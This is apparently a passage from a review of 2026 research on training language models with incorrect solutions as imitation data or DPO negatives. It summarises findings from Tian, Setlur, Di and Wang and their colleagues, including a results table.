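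In a larger study, *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that wrong solutions can be better training data than correct ones. They trained other models to imitate either the correct or the incorrect solutions that Qwen3-8B gave to mathematics problems. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 53.5% in mathematics either way. On three tests of general reasoning, it averaged 66.2% after training on incorrect solutions and 51.4% after training on correct ones. Four other models showed gaps of 10 to 14 points on those tests.

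Tian and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the mistakes, which they say discourages shortcuts. But their own classification of the errors suggests that many of the solutions marked wrong may have been right. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort 3,660 incorrect mathematics solutions by type of error, and it put 2,599 (71%) under "Evaluation System". *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026), which reuses these categories, defines evaluation errors as a wrong reference answer or a failure to read the answer correctly.

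Tian and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where only 23% of the errors fell into that category. The advantage of incorrect solutions on unfamiliar tasks shrank to an average of 1 to 2 points, and most models did better on general reasoning when trained on correct ones. Even so, imitating incorrect solutions did surprisingly little harm, which suggests that when a stronger model supplies the solutions, much of the benefit comes from the solutions themselves and not from filtering out the incorrect ones.

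### Which wrong answers help

Training a model against a wrong solution can fail because most of the solution may be sound. A solution with nine valid steps and one mistake gets one label for all ten steps. Setlur and colleagues found that DPO on ordinary pairs of correct and incorrect solutions was no better than imitation, even after they tuned $\beta$. To locate the mistakes, they then sampled several continuations from each step of a wrong solution and checked how often these reached the right answer. They cut the solution off at the first step where the chance of success was lowest, and trained the model to prefer a correct solution to this fragment.

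Training on these pairs worked as well as imitation would have with eight times as many synthetic problems, while training the model to copy its own correct solutions was equivalent to doubling the number of problems. The negative examples clearly helped, but so did the additional checking. Each step needed its own set of labelled continuations, so this method used far more labels than ordinary DPO or filtered imitation.

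Solutions with correct answers can also contain misleading steps, and a checker that tests only the final answer can't filter these solutions out. Setlur and colleagues inserted such steps into solutions that still ended in the right answer, and training on them made the model worse than it was before training.

Di and colleagues tried to make negative examples more useful by making them more convincing. They trained a model with the reward reversed, so that it earned the most for well-formatted, plausible solutions with a wrong answer. They then took three models that had already been through GRPO and trained them further with DPO, using the models' own correct answers as the good examples. The table gives the mean of seven benchmark scores. (The averages printed in the paper are lower because they divide the same totals by eight.)

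| Training after GRPO | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| Imitation of wrong answers | 43.3 | 36.4 | 26.8 |
| DPO against ordinary wrong answers | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| DPO against plausible wrong answers | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Using ordinary wrong answers as negative examples made all three models worse, while using plausible ones added between 0.3 and 0.6 points. Di and colleagues argue that a model that has already been through reinforcement learning has little left to learn from obvious mistakes. The gains were consistent across models, but they are small enough that they could easily disappear in a second run. The experiment also didn't test imitating the same correct answers without negative examples, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the negative examples. Imitating wrong answers, which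 had looked promising in the work by Tian and colleagues, lowered the average in every case.

The effect of negative examples may also change during training. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the responses a model gave at the end of training and measured, at earlier checkpoints, whether the part of the update that came from negative examples moved the model towards or away from those responses. They used the inner product of two gradients, one from the negative part of the loss and one from the loss for imitating the final responses.

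In DPO, on prompts from a different dataset, negative examples first pushed the model away from its final responses and later towards them, while positive examples did the reverse. Removing either kind of example while it was pushing away lowered the model's win rate. In PPO and GRPO, positive examples pushed towards the final responses throughout and negative ones pushed away from them. The negative push was slightly stronger in PPO, and the two roughly cancelled out in GRPO. Wang and colleagues think that pushing away from the final responses keeps the model trying alternatives, although they note that they can't tell from their measure whether the alternatives are any better.

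This opposition is odd because the algebra implies that, with strictly right-or-wrong rewards and fresh samples, the positive and negative parts should on average point in the same direction for each prompt. The PPO experiments used graded scores from a reward model, which the identity doesn't cover. For GRPO, the cause could be rewards with more than two levels, reused samples or averaging over tokens.

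Wang and colleagues then varied the weight on negative examples during training. For DPO, they gradually shifted the emphasis from positive to negative examples. For GRPO, one of their schedules increased the weight on negative examples as the number of problems the model solved on every attempt rose. Over three runs each, the adjusted versions had higher average scores than the standard ones in preference training, mathematics and tool use.
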